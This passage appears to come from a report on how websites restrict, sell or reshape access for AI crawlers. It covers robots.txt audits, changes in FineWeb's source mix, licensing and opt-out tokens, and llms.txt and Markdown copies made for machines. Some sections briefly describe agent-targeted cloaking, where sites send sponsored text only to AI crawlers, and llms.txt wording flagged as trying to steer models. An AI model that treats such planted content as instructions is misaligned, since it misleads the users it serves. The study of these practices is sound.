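In a corpus of 100 pages split evenly between outlets with high and low factual ratings, removing pages at the rate each group refuses GPTBot would leave about 22 pages from the high-rated outlets and 48 from the low-rated ones. The high-rated share would fall from 50% to about 32%. If both groups refused at the same rate, the corpus would shrink but the mix would stay the same.

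The result changes a lot with the choice of rates. Each row below starts from an even split.

| Comparison | First group refuses | Second group refuses | First group's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High against low factual rating, GPTBot in robots.txt | 55.4% | 3.7% | 32% |
| Balanced against one-sided audience, GPTBot in robots.txt | 18.5% | about 7% | 47% |
| Reputable against misinformation, ClaudeBot blocked at the server | 24.8% | 25.6% | 50% |

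The result also depends on the starting share. If good sources initially supplied 90% of the text, the rates in the first row would reduce their share to 81%.

The formula assumes that a refusal removes all of a site's text, that the crawler obeys, and that later filters treat both groups alike. It also assumes that the share of sites that refuse equals the share of text lost, which is doubtful. Longpre and colleagues found that the biggest sources refuse most often, so good outlets may lose more than 55.4% of their text. But old crawls, licences and copies on other sites restore some of it.

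### What changed in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the 2020 and 2025 parts of the FineWeb corpus, each with more than 170 billion tokens. The share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

The formula gives a similar answer. If these outlets started at 0.46% of all tokens and 55.4% of them refused, while 9.5% of the rest of the web refused (the overall rate for CCBot), their share would fall to 0.23%. The match may be partly luck, because the comparison starts three years before GPTBot existed, each Common Crawl snapshot captures a different part of the web, and two points cannot show when the decline began. The 55.4% also measures refusals of GPTBot, whereas FineWeb depends on CCBot. Still, one would expect a decline of this size if most refusals worked.

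The paper is less clear about the growth of hyperpartisan text, meaning text from strongly one-sided sources, and gives three sets of figures:

- In the section on news outlets, the hyperpartisan right's share rises from 19.3% to 24.8% and the hyperpartisan left's from 18.9% to 22.4%.
- In the section on political content, which uses the Twitter scores, the two together rise from 27.7% to 31.0%.
- In the discussion, the left's share grows by 54.6% and the right's by 43.5% between the years before and after 2023, while balanced domains lose 11.3%.

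The first two sets cannot describe the same group of sites, because the shares in the first add up to 38% in 2020. Different definitions of "hyperpartisan" probably explain some of the discrepancy, and the third set divides the years differently. All three show growth, but the relative increase could be from 12% to more than 50%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused the growth.

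To see how adding more of this text would change a corpus, the researchers sampled five million sentences from each of three groups of domains (left-wing, right-wing and balanced) and looked for words that appeared together unusually often. "Immigrant" tended to appear with "illegal", "border" and "Trump" in the right-wing sentences, while in the left-wing ones it appeared with "Republicans", "border" and "detention". Only training experiments can show whether a model picks up such associations, or whether it knows less because careful sources are missing.

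By one measure, the FineWeb corpus has become slightly more educational, which goes against the idea of a general decline. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 10,000 snippets from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the classifier that selects FineWeb-Edu. On average, 8.3% of tokens scored high enough to be included before 2022, and 9.7% have since.

Good journalism could still have been lost, since education sites refuse less often than news sites and the classifier detects school-level material, not accurate reporting. AI-written text may also have raised the average, but the study did not test for this. It covered only English.

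### Counts from 2026

More recent counts also show that news publishers often refuse AI crawlers and most other sites do not. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, visited 11,100 popular landing pages in October 2025 for its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). Of these, 12.7% refused at least one AI crawler by name. The share was 64% among newspapers, 3% among restaurants and 1% among accounting firms.

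Zyte's headline figure, that four in ten sites block AI crawlers, is much less reliable because it includes another 27.2% of sites whose robots.txt file refuses all bots without naming any. Zyte concedes in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that such a rule may be ten years old and have nothing to do with AI. The 27.2% also looks too high. A site that refuses all bots would normally refuse Google's search crawler too, yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% of the top million did. PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* reports that only 1.6% of the rules addressed to all bots close the whole site.

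Publishers now refuse Common Crawl slightly more often than OpenAI. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count of about 500 publishers by a news-industry standards body, reports that 41.3% refuse Common Crawl's CCBot and 38.1% refuse OpenAI's GPTBot. The CCBot refusals matter for public corpora such as FineWeb, whose builders cannot easily buy licences to replace what Common Crawl misses. Half of the publishers refuse no AI crawler and a quarter refuse more than 20, which suggests that owners either ignore the question or copy a long list of crawlers to block.

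Many publishers refuse AI training crawlers but allow search crawlers. In the IPTC count, 20.0% refuse OAI-SearchBot, about half the rate for GPTBot. FT Strategies, the consultancy arm of the Financial Times, found that 33 of 70 large publishers fully refuse Google-Extended, which controls whether Google may use their content to train Gemini, while all 70 leave at least part of their site open to Google's search crawler. A chatbot may therefore quote a newspaper article that is missing from the data used to train its next model.

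Companies that want AI systems to find them rarely refuse AI crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of business-software and finance startups backed by the investor Y Combinator and read their robots.txt files on 7 October 2026. Of the 569 sites that returned a usable response, 18 (3.2%) refused a training crawler and three (0.5%) refused an AI search crawler. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting nearly all of the data. They describe these sites as mostly marketing and documentation. Owners have the most reason to reword this kind of text for AI agents, and training crawlers can collect almost all of it.

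The biggest change among publishers in 2026 has been the spread of refusal by default, where a site allows only the bots on an approved list. Reuters and Time both switched to this policy in May, and Time's list has about 70 bots, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the owner of The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch made the same change that month. The Journal's list has more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI.

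A default refusal fixes the misspelled and missing crawler names that Longpre and colleagues found. It also covers crawlers the site owner has never heard of, and the analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots. Known Agents found default refusals at only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed a single robots.txt signal for refusing AI training, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

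### Whether refused pages stay out

All these counts record what website owners ask for. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence on whether crawlers comply. The Duke University team recorded visits to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks, and watched how the bots responded.

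Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Bots that gather data for search-engine marketing complied most, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. Crawlers that collect AI training data fell in between, yet this is one of the two studies that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite as evidence that the large developers' crawlers comply. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier, smaller test in which six of seven AI bots respected robots.txt, as their operators had promised. ByteDance had made no such promise for the seventh, Bytespider, which ignored the file.

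Some of these results are based on few visits. GPTBot visited the 36 sites a total of 1,225 times during the study and ClaudeBot 684 times, so the two-week trials on one site captured only some of those visits. Some apparent violations also came from impostors, because any bot can call itself GPTBot.

TollBit, which sells AI firms access to publishers' pages, reported a less favourable figure. According to Digiday, it found that 30% of AI bot visits in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. TollBit earns money if publishers conclude that robots.txt is not enough. Its figure also includes user-triggered bots such as ChatGPT-User, which follow looser rules, so it does not measure how often training crawlers violate robots.txt.

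The evidence suggests that the declared training crawlers of the large American companies mostly stay away from sites that refuse them, but scrapers that hide their identity do not. An executive at the publisher People Inc. told an industry event in May 2026 that companies that run such scrapers take articles and resell them. If AI developers are among the buyers, a site's refusal keeps its text from developers that rely on their own crawlers and comply with refusals, but not from those that buy from scrapers.

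Old crawls reduce the effect for everyone. If half of a corpus predates the refusals, and the refusals cut good sources from 50% to 32% of the newer half, good sources would make up about 41% of the whole corpus. The older half does not cover recent events, so the full effect applies to those events.

The audits classify text by the domain it came from, which makes copies on other sites hard to account for. Reuters sells its reports to other news organizations, so a crawler that cannot fetch a story from Reuters may find it, word for word, on a client's site. Smaller sites rewrite the news without paying for it. When a careful report reappears on a hyperpartisan site, it counts as hyperpartisan text. The fall in highly factual sources in FineWeb may therefore exaggerate how much accurate reporting the dataset has lost. No audit has traced individual articles to find out how many reach the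 dataset through copies, or how much of the original detail survives the rewriting.

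## Payment, licences and opt-out rules

Owners who want firmer control than robots.txt offers can withhold the text, block crawlers at the network level, or sell access. Each method can affect training, retrieval, or both.

### How owners restrict and sell access

A paywall blocks both uses if the server sends the full article only to subscribers. With many paywalls, though, the server sends everyone the whole article and a script in the reader's browser hides it, so a crawler that doesn't run scripts still gets the text. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl had collected paywalled news articles in this way.

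Network-level blocking can be more selective. A company such as Cloudflare sits between a site and its visitors and blocks crawlers that the owner has not allowed. If a newspaper's pages carry adverts, Cloudflare's default for new domains would keep its bridge article out of new training crawls, but a chatbot's search index could still include it.

In the pay-per-crawl system that Cloudflare announced in July 2025, a crawler that requests a page receives error code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price. If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page and bills the operator. The site's owner chooses which crawlers to charge, so the method can cover training, retrieval or both. But the charge is for each request, regardless of how the text is used afterwards. A chatbot's operator pays each time the chatbot downloads the bridge article for a new conversation,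 whereas a developer collecting the article for training could pay once and use it in every later model.

Licences can set terms for how content is used. The New York Times's 2025 agreement with Amazon covers both training and the display of summaries in products such as Alexa. According to thekeyword.co, Microsoft has a programme that pays publishers who contribute to Copilot's answers, which is a retrieval use.

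Such deals suit publishers large enough to negotiate. A regional newspaper has little bargaining power alone, because a chatbot can usually find another page on the same subject. Under a collective licence, one body negotiates for many publishers. The RSL Collective, founded in September 2025, follows this model, and its members can ask for payment per crawl or per AI answer that uses their work. The terms can cover both training and retrieval, but they bring in money only if AI developers agree to them.

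### A shared opt-out from training

Site owners who refuse AI training currently have to list each company's crawler by name. Kevin Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which the Anthropic engineer submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on 30 October 2026, would let them refuse all participating companies at once. The IETF develops technical standards for the internet. Kelley's proposal puts a "policy token" in robots.txt where a crawler's name would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

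```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The rule with the longest matching path takes precedence, so this site allows training only on its press kit. Exceptions like this could change the content of a training corpus as well as its size. For example, a construction company could allow training on its press releases about a bridge but withhold its technical reports on it.

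Cloudflare already offers a more detailed signal that lets a site allow search, refuse training and state no preference about text given to a model while it answers. But it needs a new kind of line in robots.txt, and Google's software discards lines it does not recognise, according to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Kelley's token uses only existing kinds of line. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, sees this as the token's main advantage over a similar mechanism that an IETF working group had already adopted.

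The draft defines AI training as using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative model (Kessler, 2026, *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*). This appears to cover post-training as well as pretraining. It excludes retrieval, search ranking and classification, so a newspaper can refuse training and still appear in chatbot answers.

This draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and people submit more than 1,000 a year. Cooper still thinks it could become the standard in practice, because the largest search and AI companies plan to support it. They plan to start at different times and won't all treat the token the same way.

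| Company | When it will honour the token | What a refusal will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has begun work on support; no completion date | Training |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training and, by default, retrieval for Gemini answers |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training; retrieval has a separate setting |
| Meta | No commitment | Nothing so far |

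The wording in the OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. It may be narrower than Kelley's definition if the company does not count later fine-tuning as "foundational". OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls, but Sasson found no statement of which applies when a site's token conflicts with its GPTBot rule. That matters to licensed publishers such as Le Monde, which allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others.

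According to Abu-Fadel, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, but Meta has not committed to this way of expressing them. Technical SEO News, the site that published Sasson's article, reports that Meta's commercial terms from 30 October give it the right to crawl and train on the website of any business that uses its products. If so, a hotel that advertises on Instagram may have licensed its pages to Meta without negotiating or being paid.

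### Objections to the token

Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR, objects that training stays permitted until a publisher opts out. Under the draft, a site without the token has expressed no preference, even if it has a general rule against all bots. Reuters admits only approved bots, but it would still have to add the token, because a company that collects its pages for search would otherwise find no stated preference about training on them.

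The legal effect of an owner's silence depends on the country. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows text mining of lawfully accessible material unless the owner has reserved the right, so silence largely means permission. The token could also have some effect in Europe, because the companies that signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI have committed to follow machine-readable preferences, as Cooper notes. In the United States, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would reverse the default by requiring companies to get consent before they train on copyrighted work.

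A second objection is that AI companies can still get copies of the text elsewhere. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for publishers, called the token "window dressing". He told Digiday, in an article that Abu-Fadel summarises, that the AI companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. Like any robots.txt rule, the token also has no effect on reprints on other sites.

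Developers could check the preferences attached to archived pages, since Common Crawl stores the robots.txt files it collects. That would help with future snapshots, but older files do not contain the token. Under the draft's rule, the owners of those sites have stated no preference, even if they blocked every AI crawler by name.

The four companies' crawlers seem to check robots.txt often enough to notice a new rule. The analytics firm ScalePost counted about a billion requests from these crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt, but a crawler can read that file once and then download many pages, and 0.15% still amounts to about 1.5 million checks, or nearly 1,000 per property per day. These figures don't measure whether the crawlers obey the rules they read.

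Sasson points out that a crawler that obeys the token may still download the page, because the token only governs how the page is used. An owner who wants to save bandwidth also needs to block the crawler.

### What refusal costs a publisher

Google's position in search makes the choice harder, because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI. Computer Weekly explains that for two years, a site that wanted to leave AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's results, had to leave the ordinary results too. Few newspapers could give up their place in those results.

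In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training, fine-tuning and grounding, which is Google's term for basing an answer on retrieved pages. The order, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), also bars Google from lowering a site's search ranking for opting out. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that Google had released a setting for its AI search features to sites worldwide by the end of August.

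That setting does not affect training. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* tells owners who want to limit training to use Google-Extended, the robots.txt rule that also covers grounding in the Gemini app. It also warns that content from other sites may still appear in the AI features and may resemble what the owner withdrew. A newspaper that removes its bridge article from AI Overviews may therefore find a rival's rewrite there instead.

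Google will treat the shared token as a Google-Extended refusal unless the site has a separate Google-Extended rule. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training but keep grounding. A newspaper that wants the Gemini app to cite its article must therefore let Google train on it. This gives publishers a reason to allow training on text they might otherwise withhold. Many of the publishers who responded to the CMA asked for separate controls for each use. The CMA replied that it had not yet seen a convincing case for more detailed controls.

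Microsoft's new preferences separate training from grounding. The company is retiring two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that sites have used to limit AI use of their pages. Once it finds either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags across the whole site. A newspaper that updates its sports pages first could therefore accidentally allow grounding on local news pages that still rely on the old tags.

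Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, estimated how many visits news sites lost by refusing AI crawlers. Their main sample is 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which refused at least one AI crawler in robots.txt at some point, mostly from mid to late 2023. Because the refusals began in different weeks, Zhao and Berman could compare each site that had just refused with sites that had not yet done so or never did. They subtracted the change in weekly visits at the comparison sites from the change at the refusing sites over the same period. The difference measures the effect of refusal if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

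Visits fell by about 7% within six weeks. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only SimilarWeb's was clearly different from zero, with a range of roughly 1% to 13%. Comscore's data matter most because they record browsing by US households, which excludes bots. Their range included a small increase, and an alternative statistical method reduced the estimated loss to about 2%.

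Several checks support the finding. Traffic to the two groups of sites followed similar trends before the refusals, and falling traffic did not predict which sites would refuse next. When Zhao and Berman gave the refusing sites random fake start dates, none of the 50 trials produced as large a fall. Of the 24 refusing sites, 19 had changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time.

The estimate has important limits. The newspapers chose when to refuse, so something else they did that month could have reduced their traffic. The loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks, and sites ranked 101st to 500th showed no loss. The main analysis also stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews.

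The study's explanation for the loss is its weakest part. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the refusing newspapers less often, so fewer readers thought to visit them. But the first refusals targeted OpenAI's crawlers, and refusing a training crawler removes nothing from existing models. A loss within six weeks would have to come mainly through retrieval, and they report that chatbots sent newspapers few visitors then. The study gives large newspapers a reason to be cautious, but it can't show how many visits they would lose by refusing today.

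If the median newspaper in the sample lost 7% of its 3.6 million daily visits, it would have about 250,000 fewer. If each visit earned one cent, it would lose $2,500 a day. At half a cent per crawl, AI companies would have to pay for 500,000 crawls a day to make up for it. The properties in ScalePost's count received at most about 670,000 crawls a day on average from the four companies, so charging would cover the loss only if most of those crawls continued at that price. Both the one cent and the half cent are invented, and a publisher with valuable subscriptions or a better licence could get a different result.

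### Who loses access

Large laboratories lose the least when publishers refuse crawlers, because they can buy licences, pay per crawl, and use text they collected earlier. Publishers also have a reason to admit the laboratories' search crawlers, which may bring readers.

A new entrant lacks the money and name recognition of established AI developers. Site owners who admit only approved bots will block its crawler before they have heard of it. *aipref update* describes the general problem that a new crawler gets only a site's default instructions until the owner learns about it, and those may be stricter than the owner would want for that crawler's purpose. A posted price per crawl could let the entrant buy pages without negotiating with thousands of owners, but the bill would still be large. A corpus the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, would have 15 billion pages at 1,000 tokens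 each. At a tenth of a cent per page, it would cost $15 million, plus the cost of any pages the entrant buys and then filters out.

An academic group that relies on Common Crawl usually can't pay publishers. When a publisher refuses Common Crawl's crawler, selling a licence to OpenAI doesn't put the publisher's articles back in the public archive. Outsiders also lose a way to check what models learn. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could measure the decline of highly factual sources in FineWeb because anyone can download the dataset. Nobody outside a company can do the same for its private corpus of licensed text.

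Archives can lose access to sites even when nobody uses the archives to train a model. In August 2025 Reddit limited the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to Reddit's homepage, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Such a block also stops historians and researchers such as Longpre and colleagues. Kelley's token could ease this conflict by letting a site refuse training but allow collection. But publishers will have little reason to reopen their sites to archives as long as AI companies make no promise about archived copies.

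### The case for payment and the case for a commons

Publishers argue that reporting costs money and that an AI answer can replace the visits that fund it. They let Google use their pages in exchange for readers, and Google then used the same pages to answer readers directly. The CMA expects that control over this use will strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals. Paying publishers may also benefit AI developers, because if local newspapers close, later models will have less human reporting to learn from at any price.

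Supporters of an open commons reply that a priced web favours those who can already pay. Licences keep good journalism in a few private corpora, while public ones fill up with pages from sites whose owners want them copied. These include marketing sites and, judging by the robots.txt audits, most sources with poor factual ratings. Students, small companies and public-interest researchers would then build and study models trained on worse text.

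Giving publishers control over their text does not always favour the largest company. Google has obtained publishers' text through its search crawler without a separate agreement, while its rivals have had to negotiate, and the CMA expects its order to make access more equal. Publishers' control conflicts more sharply with research and preservation. Many publishers might refuse a commercial developer but welcome a university or a library, yet the token covers AI training as a single category. A newspaper that wanted to allow its text in a university's small language model but not in the next version of GPT would still need separate permissions or rules for individual crawlers.

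## Page summaries and copies made for machines

Site owners who give AI systems access can also choose what those systems read. Some publish a summary of their site for language models, some serve plain-text copies of their pages, and a few offer functions that an agent can call instead of reading the page.

### What an llms.txt file contains

The best-known format for a summary comes from Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the company Answer.AI, proposed that sites put a short guide at a predictable address, so that an agent need not work through menus, adverts and scripts. The guide uses Markdown, a way of marking headings, lists and links in plain text. The newspaper that reported the bridge closure might publish this one:

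```
# Millford Gazette

> Daily newspaper covering Millford and the surrounding valley.

Council and court reports are free. Other articles need a subscription.

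## News

- [Mill Bridge closure](/news/mill-bridge.md): Bridge shut for repairs, reopening in spring
- [Council reports](/council/index.md): Votes and decisions since 2019

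## Optional

- [Advertising](/advertise.md): Rates and formats
```

Only the title is required. The line after the ">" summarizes the site, each link can have a note, and an agent short of space can skip the "Optional" part. The site's owner decides what to include. In this example, the note on the bridge gives a reopening date but omits the engineers' doubts about it.

Unlike robots.txt, llms.txt does not permit or forbid anything, despite the similar name. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey of web standards in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, and they treat preferences about AI training as separate from both.

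The links in the example end in ".md" because Howard also proposed that sites offer a Markdown copy of each useful page. The copy should contain the whole article without the page's layout.

Google and Microsoft are developing a different approach, a draft standard called WebMCP. According to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a page registers functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs, and an agent in the user's browser can call them. A hotel could register a function that takes two dates and returns the free rooms and their prices. Developers can register a function with a script or, as InfoQ (2026) shows, by adding a few attributes to an existing form. WebMCP was still experimental in September 2026, with a trial running in Chrome, according to Freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026).

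| Format | What the owner publishes | What a training crawler could collect |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Rules for crawlers | No page text |
| llms.txt | A summary of the site, with links | The summary |
| Markdown copy | One page's text without its layout | The full text, if the copy is complete |
| WebMCP | Functions that agents call in a browser | Perhaps a function's description, but not its results |

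Such changes can make a site much easier for agents to use. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of one online shop and gave the second clearer labels and machine-readable product data. AI agents fully completed 134 of 150 tasks on the second version and 74 of 150 on the first. The second version also had extra evidence about its products, so format may not explain the whole gap. The experiment tested only how agents used the shops, and nobody trained a model on either version.

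### Who publishes the file and what fetches it

Howard expected agents to use llms.txt mainly while answering questions, though he noted that training runs could use it too. Most files seem to get little use of either kind. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined 137,210 domains that use web analytics from Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company. Of these, 28% published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026.

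The other 3% received about 22,000 requests. Tools that audit sites for search marketing made 21.7% of them, AI agents and the services behind them 10.5%, training crawlers 5.3% (1,179 requests), and bots that fetch pages for AI search 1.1%. A training crawler has to fetch a file only once for a developer to keep the text, so a month without requests does not show that a file stays out of training data.

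AI bots never requested llms.txt on sites that didn't have the file. Linehan infers that they do not guess the address and request the file only when a link, an index or a user points them to it. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, gave 15 coding agents and assistants the address of a documentation page on a site that had an llms.txt file. None requested the file in any of its three trials. They already had the address of the page they needed, so the test reveals little about how agents explore an unfamiliar site. Claude Code, one of the 15, was among the AI tools that requested llms.txt most often in the Ahrefs data.

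The 28% is too high for the web as a whole. People who install Ahrefs' software tend to be technically skilled and already work on their search rankings, so they are more likely to try a file that marketers recommend. Linehan calls the figure an upper bound. SE Ranking, another search-marketing company, found the file on 10.1% of nearly 300,000 domains (Deda, 2025, *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?*).

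Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) found an llms.txt file on 8.3% of the top 10,000 domains, but its check was inconclusive for 4,211 of them. Among the domains with a clear result, the rate was 14%. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found a similar rate, 17%, among 6,648 popular domains that returned a web page.

Deda also tested whether having an llms.txt file helps a site get cited. A statistical model that predicted how often AI answers cite a domain became more accurate when this variable was removed. This is unsurprising if AI search bots rarely fetch the file. The test covered only retrieval, and a file that never affects a citation could still end up in a training corpus.

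### Common Crawl's experiment

The most direct evidence on training data comes from Common Crawl, whose archive is the starting point for many corpora. According to *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), Common Crawl added about 5.2 million llms.txt addresses to its July crawl, using a random sample of hosts (sites or subdomains) that it had recently fetched without problems. It also added 27,394 hosts where its two previous crawls had found the file.

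The crawler tried 4.9 million of these addresses, of which 68.4% had no such file and 11.7% returned text. Including hosts already known to have the file raises that second rate by at most half a percentage point. Many of the remaining sites returned an ordinary web page or their robots.txt file. Common Crawl also looked for a longer version, llms-full.txt, at a smaller sample of addresses and got text from fewer than 1% of them.

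Ordinary crawling appears to find few of these files. The July crawl covered 40.5 million hosts, according to Common Crawl (2026). If about 11% of them have an llms.txt file, that is about 4.5 million hosts. The two earlier crawls had found only 27,394, less than 1% as many. Most of the files in the July archive are there because Common Crawl requested them directly.

Common Crawl discarded empty files and analysed the remaining 584,107. About 68% came from a template, and software from a few companies produced most of those.

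| Producer | Files | With a summary | Median links | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wix, a website builder | 241,448 | 94% | 3 | 719 |
| All in One SEO, a WordPress plugin | 73,136 | 0% | 138 | 8,772 |
| Yoast, a WordPress plugin | 40,509 | 82% | 21 | 729 |
| GoDaddy, for domains on sale | 14,711 | 100% | 0 | 148 |
| Not identified | 197,612 | 64% | 11 | 1,000 |

Few files are the curated guides Howard had in mind. Half have the complete structure, but only a third include a note with any link, and 23% contain no links. The full analysis, Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, reports that 44% give the address of a service that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call functions on a site's server. Nearly all of these files come from Wix sites. They direct agents to the service, so the archive captures the service's address but not the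 information it provides.

Common Crawl sorted 87,941 of the English files that did not come from a template into 20 topics, none of which was news. The largest topics were instructions for shopping agents (14%) and the opening hours and contact details of local businesses (13%). Fewer than 1% of all the files contained wording that Common Crawl's keyword search flagged as an attempt to steer the model.

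Some owners mistook the file for a way to refuse crawlers. They refused AI training in 342 files and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in 32. Common Crawl was able to check the robots.txt files of 31 of those 32 sites, and none blocked CCBot. Those sites' pages therefore remain available to anyone who builds a corpus from Common Crawl's archive.

The experiment shows that the files can enter a training archive in large numbers. It did not trace them into a finished corpus, and many would probably not reach one. A pipeline designed for web pages may skip plain-text files. FineWeb's punctuation rule would reject a typical All in One SEO file because most of its lines end in a link. The Wix files share so much wording that deduplication would probably remove many. But the invented newspaper file would pass FineWeb's three line rules, because two of its eight lines end in a full stop, only three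 are shorter than 30 characters and none repeats.

The llms.txt files could also add only a small amount of text. They hold 5.36 billion tokens, while the average snapshot in FineWeb had about 375 billion left after the first filters. Even if every llms.txt file passed those filters, the files would make up between 1% and 2% of the text at that stage.

### What publishers serve to AI systems

Full copies of pages could matter more than summaries, because they contain the text AI developers want. Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* reports that Time is converting all its pages to Markdown. Time redirects the AI bots on its approved list to these copies, while people get the ordinary pages. Time hopes the copies will help it appear more often in AI search, which would also help it sell brands a service for shaping how AI search presents them.

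The Economist is more cautious because it earns its money from subscriptions. It has limited its trial to marketing text and material for business customers, all of which was already outside the paywall. A third large publisher, which Digiday does not name, is trying WebMCP, partly because sending full pages to bots costs money. Scott Messer, a consultant to publishers, doubts that most of them should bother. He argues that publishers lose money on the machine version if an agent's visit brings no click, advert view or payment.

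One way to cover that cost is to put advertising in the machine version, and Chen and colleagues found a case of this. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 16 identities, including an ordinary Chrome browser, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. They fetched each page three times as Chrome to measure how much it normally varied, and counted only differences larger than that. Before comparing pages, they extracted the main text with trafilatura, which FineWeb also uses, so many of the differences they found could also reach a training corpus.

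| Request sent as | Sites where the text differed |
|---|---|
| Chrome again | 0.9% |
| A bot with an unknown name | 2.9% |
| CCBot | 3.9% |
| ClaudeBot | 4.1% |
| GPTBot | 4.3% |
| Chrome, asking for Markdown | 6.2% |

Most of the differences for training crawlers are unrelated to AI, since an unknown bot got nearly as many. Some sites send a shorter page to anything that is not a browser. The rate for Markdown is higher, even though it is a share of all sites in the sample, including those with no Markdown copy to send.

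Chen and colleagues found four sites with text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. One site belonged to a major news publisher. On all three pages they sampled there, the site sent a bank's sponsored text to every AI crawler they imitated, but not to Chrome or Google's search crawler. They do not name the publisher, but they cite a report of the same practice at Time.

Their crawlers imitated the AI companies' crawlers but used IP addresses that don't belong to those companies. A site that checks addresses may treat the real GPTBot differently, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

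### Effects on a training corpus

Supporters promise that copies made for machines will contain less clutter. TollBit, which makes Time's copies, claims that they use 90% fewer tokens than the page's full code, but developers already strip out most of that code before training. *EcoGEO* (2026), a study of AI search agents, found that the reading tool Crawl4AI turned web pages into text substantially equivalent to Markdown versions generated directly from the same templates. Clean copies might still help with tables or complicated layouts, where extraction programs make mistakes, but none of these studies measured the effect on a trained model.

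More Markdown could also change how models write. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that the Markdown already in training data shapes models' prose, though it concedes that nobody except the developers knows how much of that data is Markdown. If the paper is right, copies made for machines might make headings and bullet points still more common in models' answers, but this is conjecture.

Machine copies can add duplicates when a site gives them their own addresses, because a crawler can then collect both versions. Suppose the bridge article has 600 words and its Markdown copy adds 150 words of advertising at the end. The two versions would share 80% of their five-word runs, so FineWeb's program would flag them as duplicates about 92% of the time. It would then keep one at random, with an even chance of keeping the one with the advertising. If the site instead published a 60-word summary,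 the summary and the article would share under 10% of their runs, and the summary would almost certainly stay in the corpus as a separate document.

If the site instead chooses which version to serve based on the crawler's name, as Time does, the crawler collects only the machine copy. The corpus then has no duplicate to remove, and its only version of the page includes whatever the copy adds and lacks whatever it leaves out.

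A summary does the most harm when it is the only version a crawler can get. If the Gazette closes its bridge article to crawlers but leaves llms.txt open, a later model could learn only the reopening date. Summaries also go out of date. The 31 sites whose llms.txt files wrongly listed CCBot as refused are a small, measured example. Training experiments have separately tested how models fare when developers themselves rewrite web text.

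Publishers such as The Economist may open their promotional text to machines while keeping their reporting closed. Audits of robots.txt files have found that startups' marketing sites rarely refuse training crawlers, while reputable news sites often do. A magazine that closed 20,000 articles and opened 50 sales pages would contribute only the sales pages to new crawls. Researchers have measured which sites refuse crawlers, but not how much these choices have raised the share of promotional text in any corpus.

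WebMCP could lead site owners to remove some text from the web. The major AI companies' crawlers do not run the scripts on a page, as Chen and colleagues note, so they cannot call the hotel's function to get its prices. If the hotel stopped listing prices on its pages because agents use the function, later corpora would not contain them. WebMCP is still in trial, and there is no evidence yet that owners are removing text because of it.

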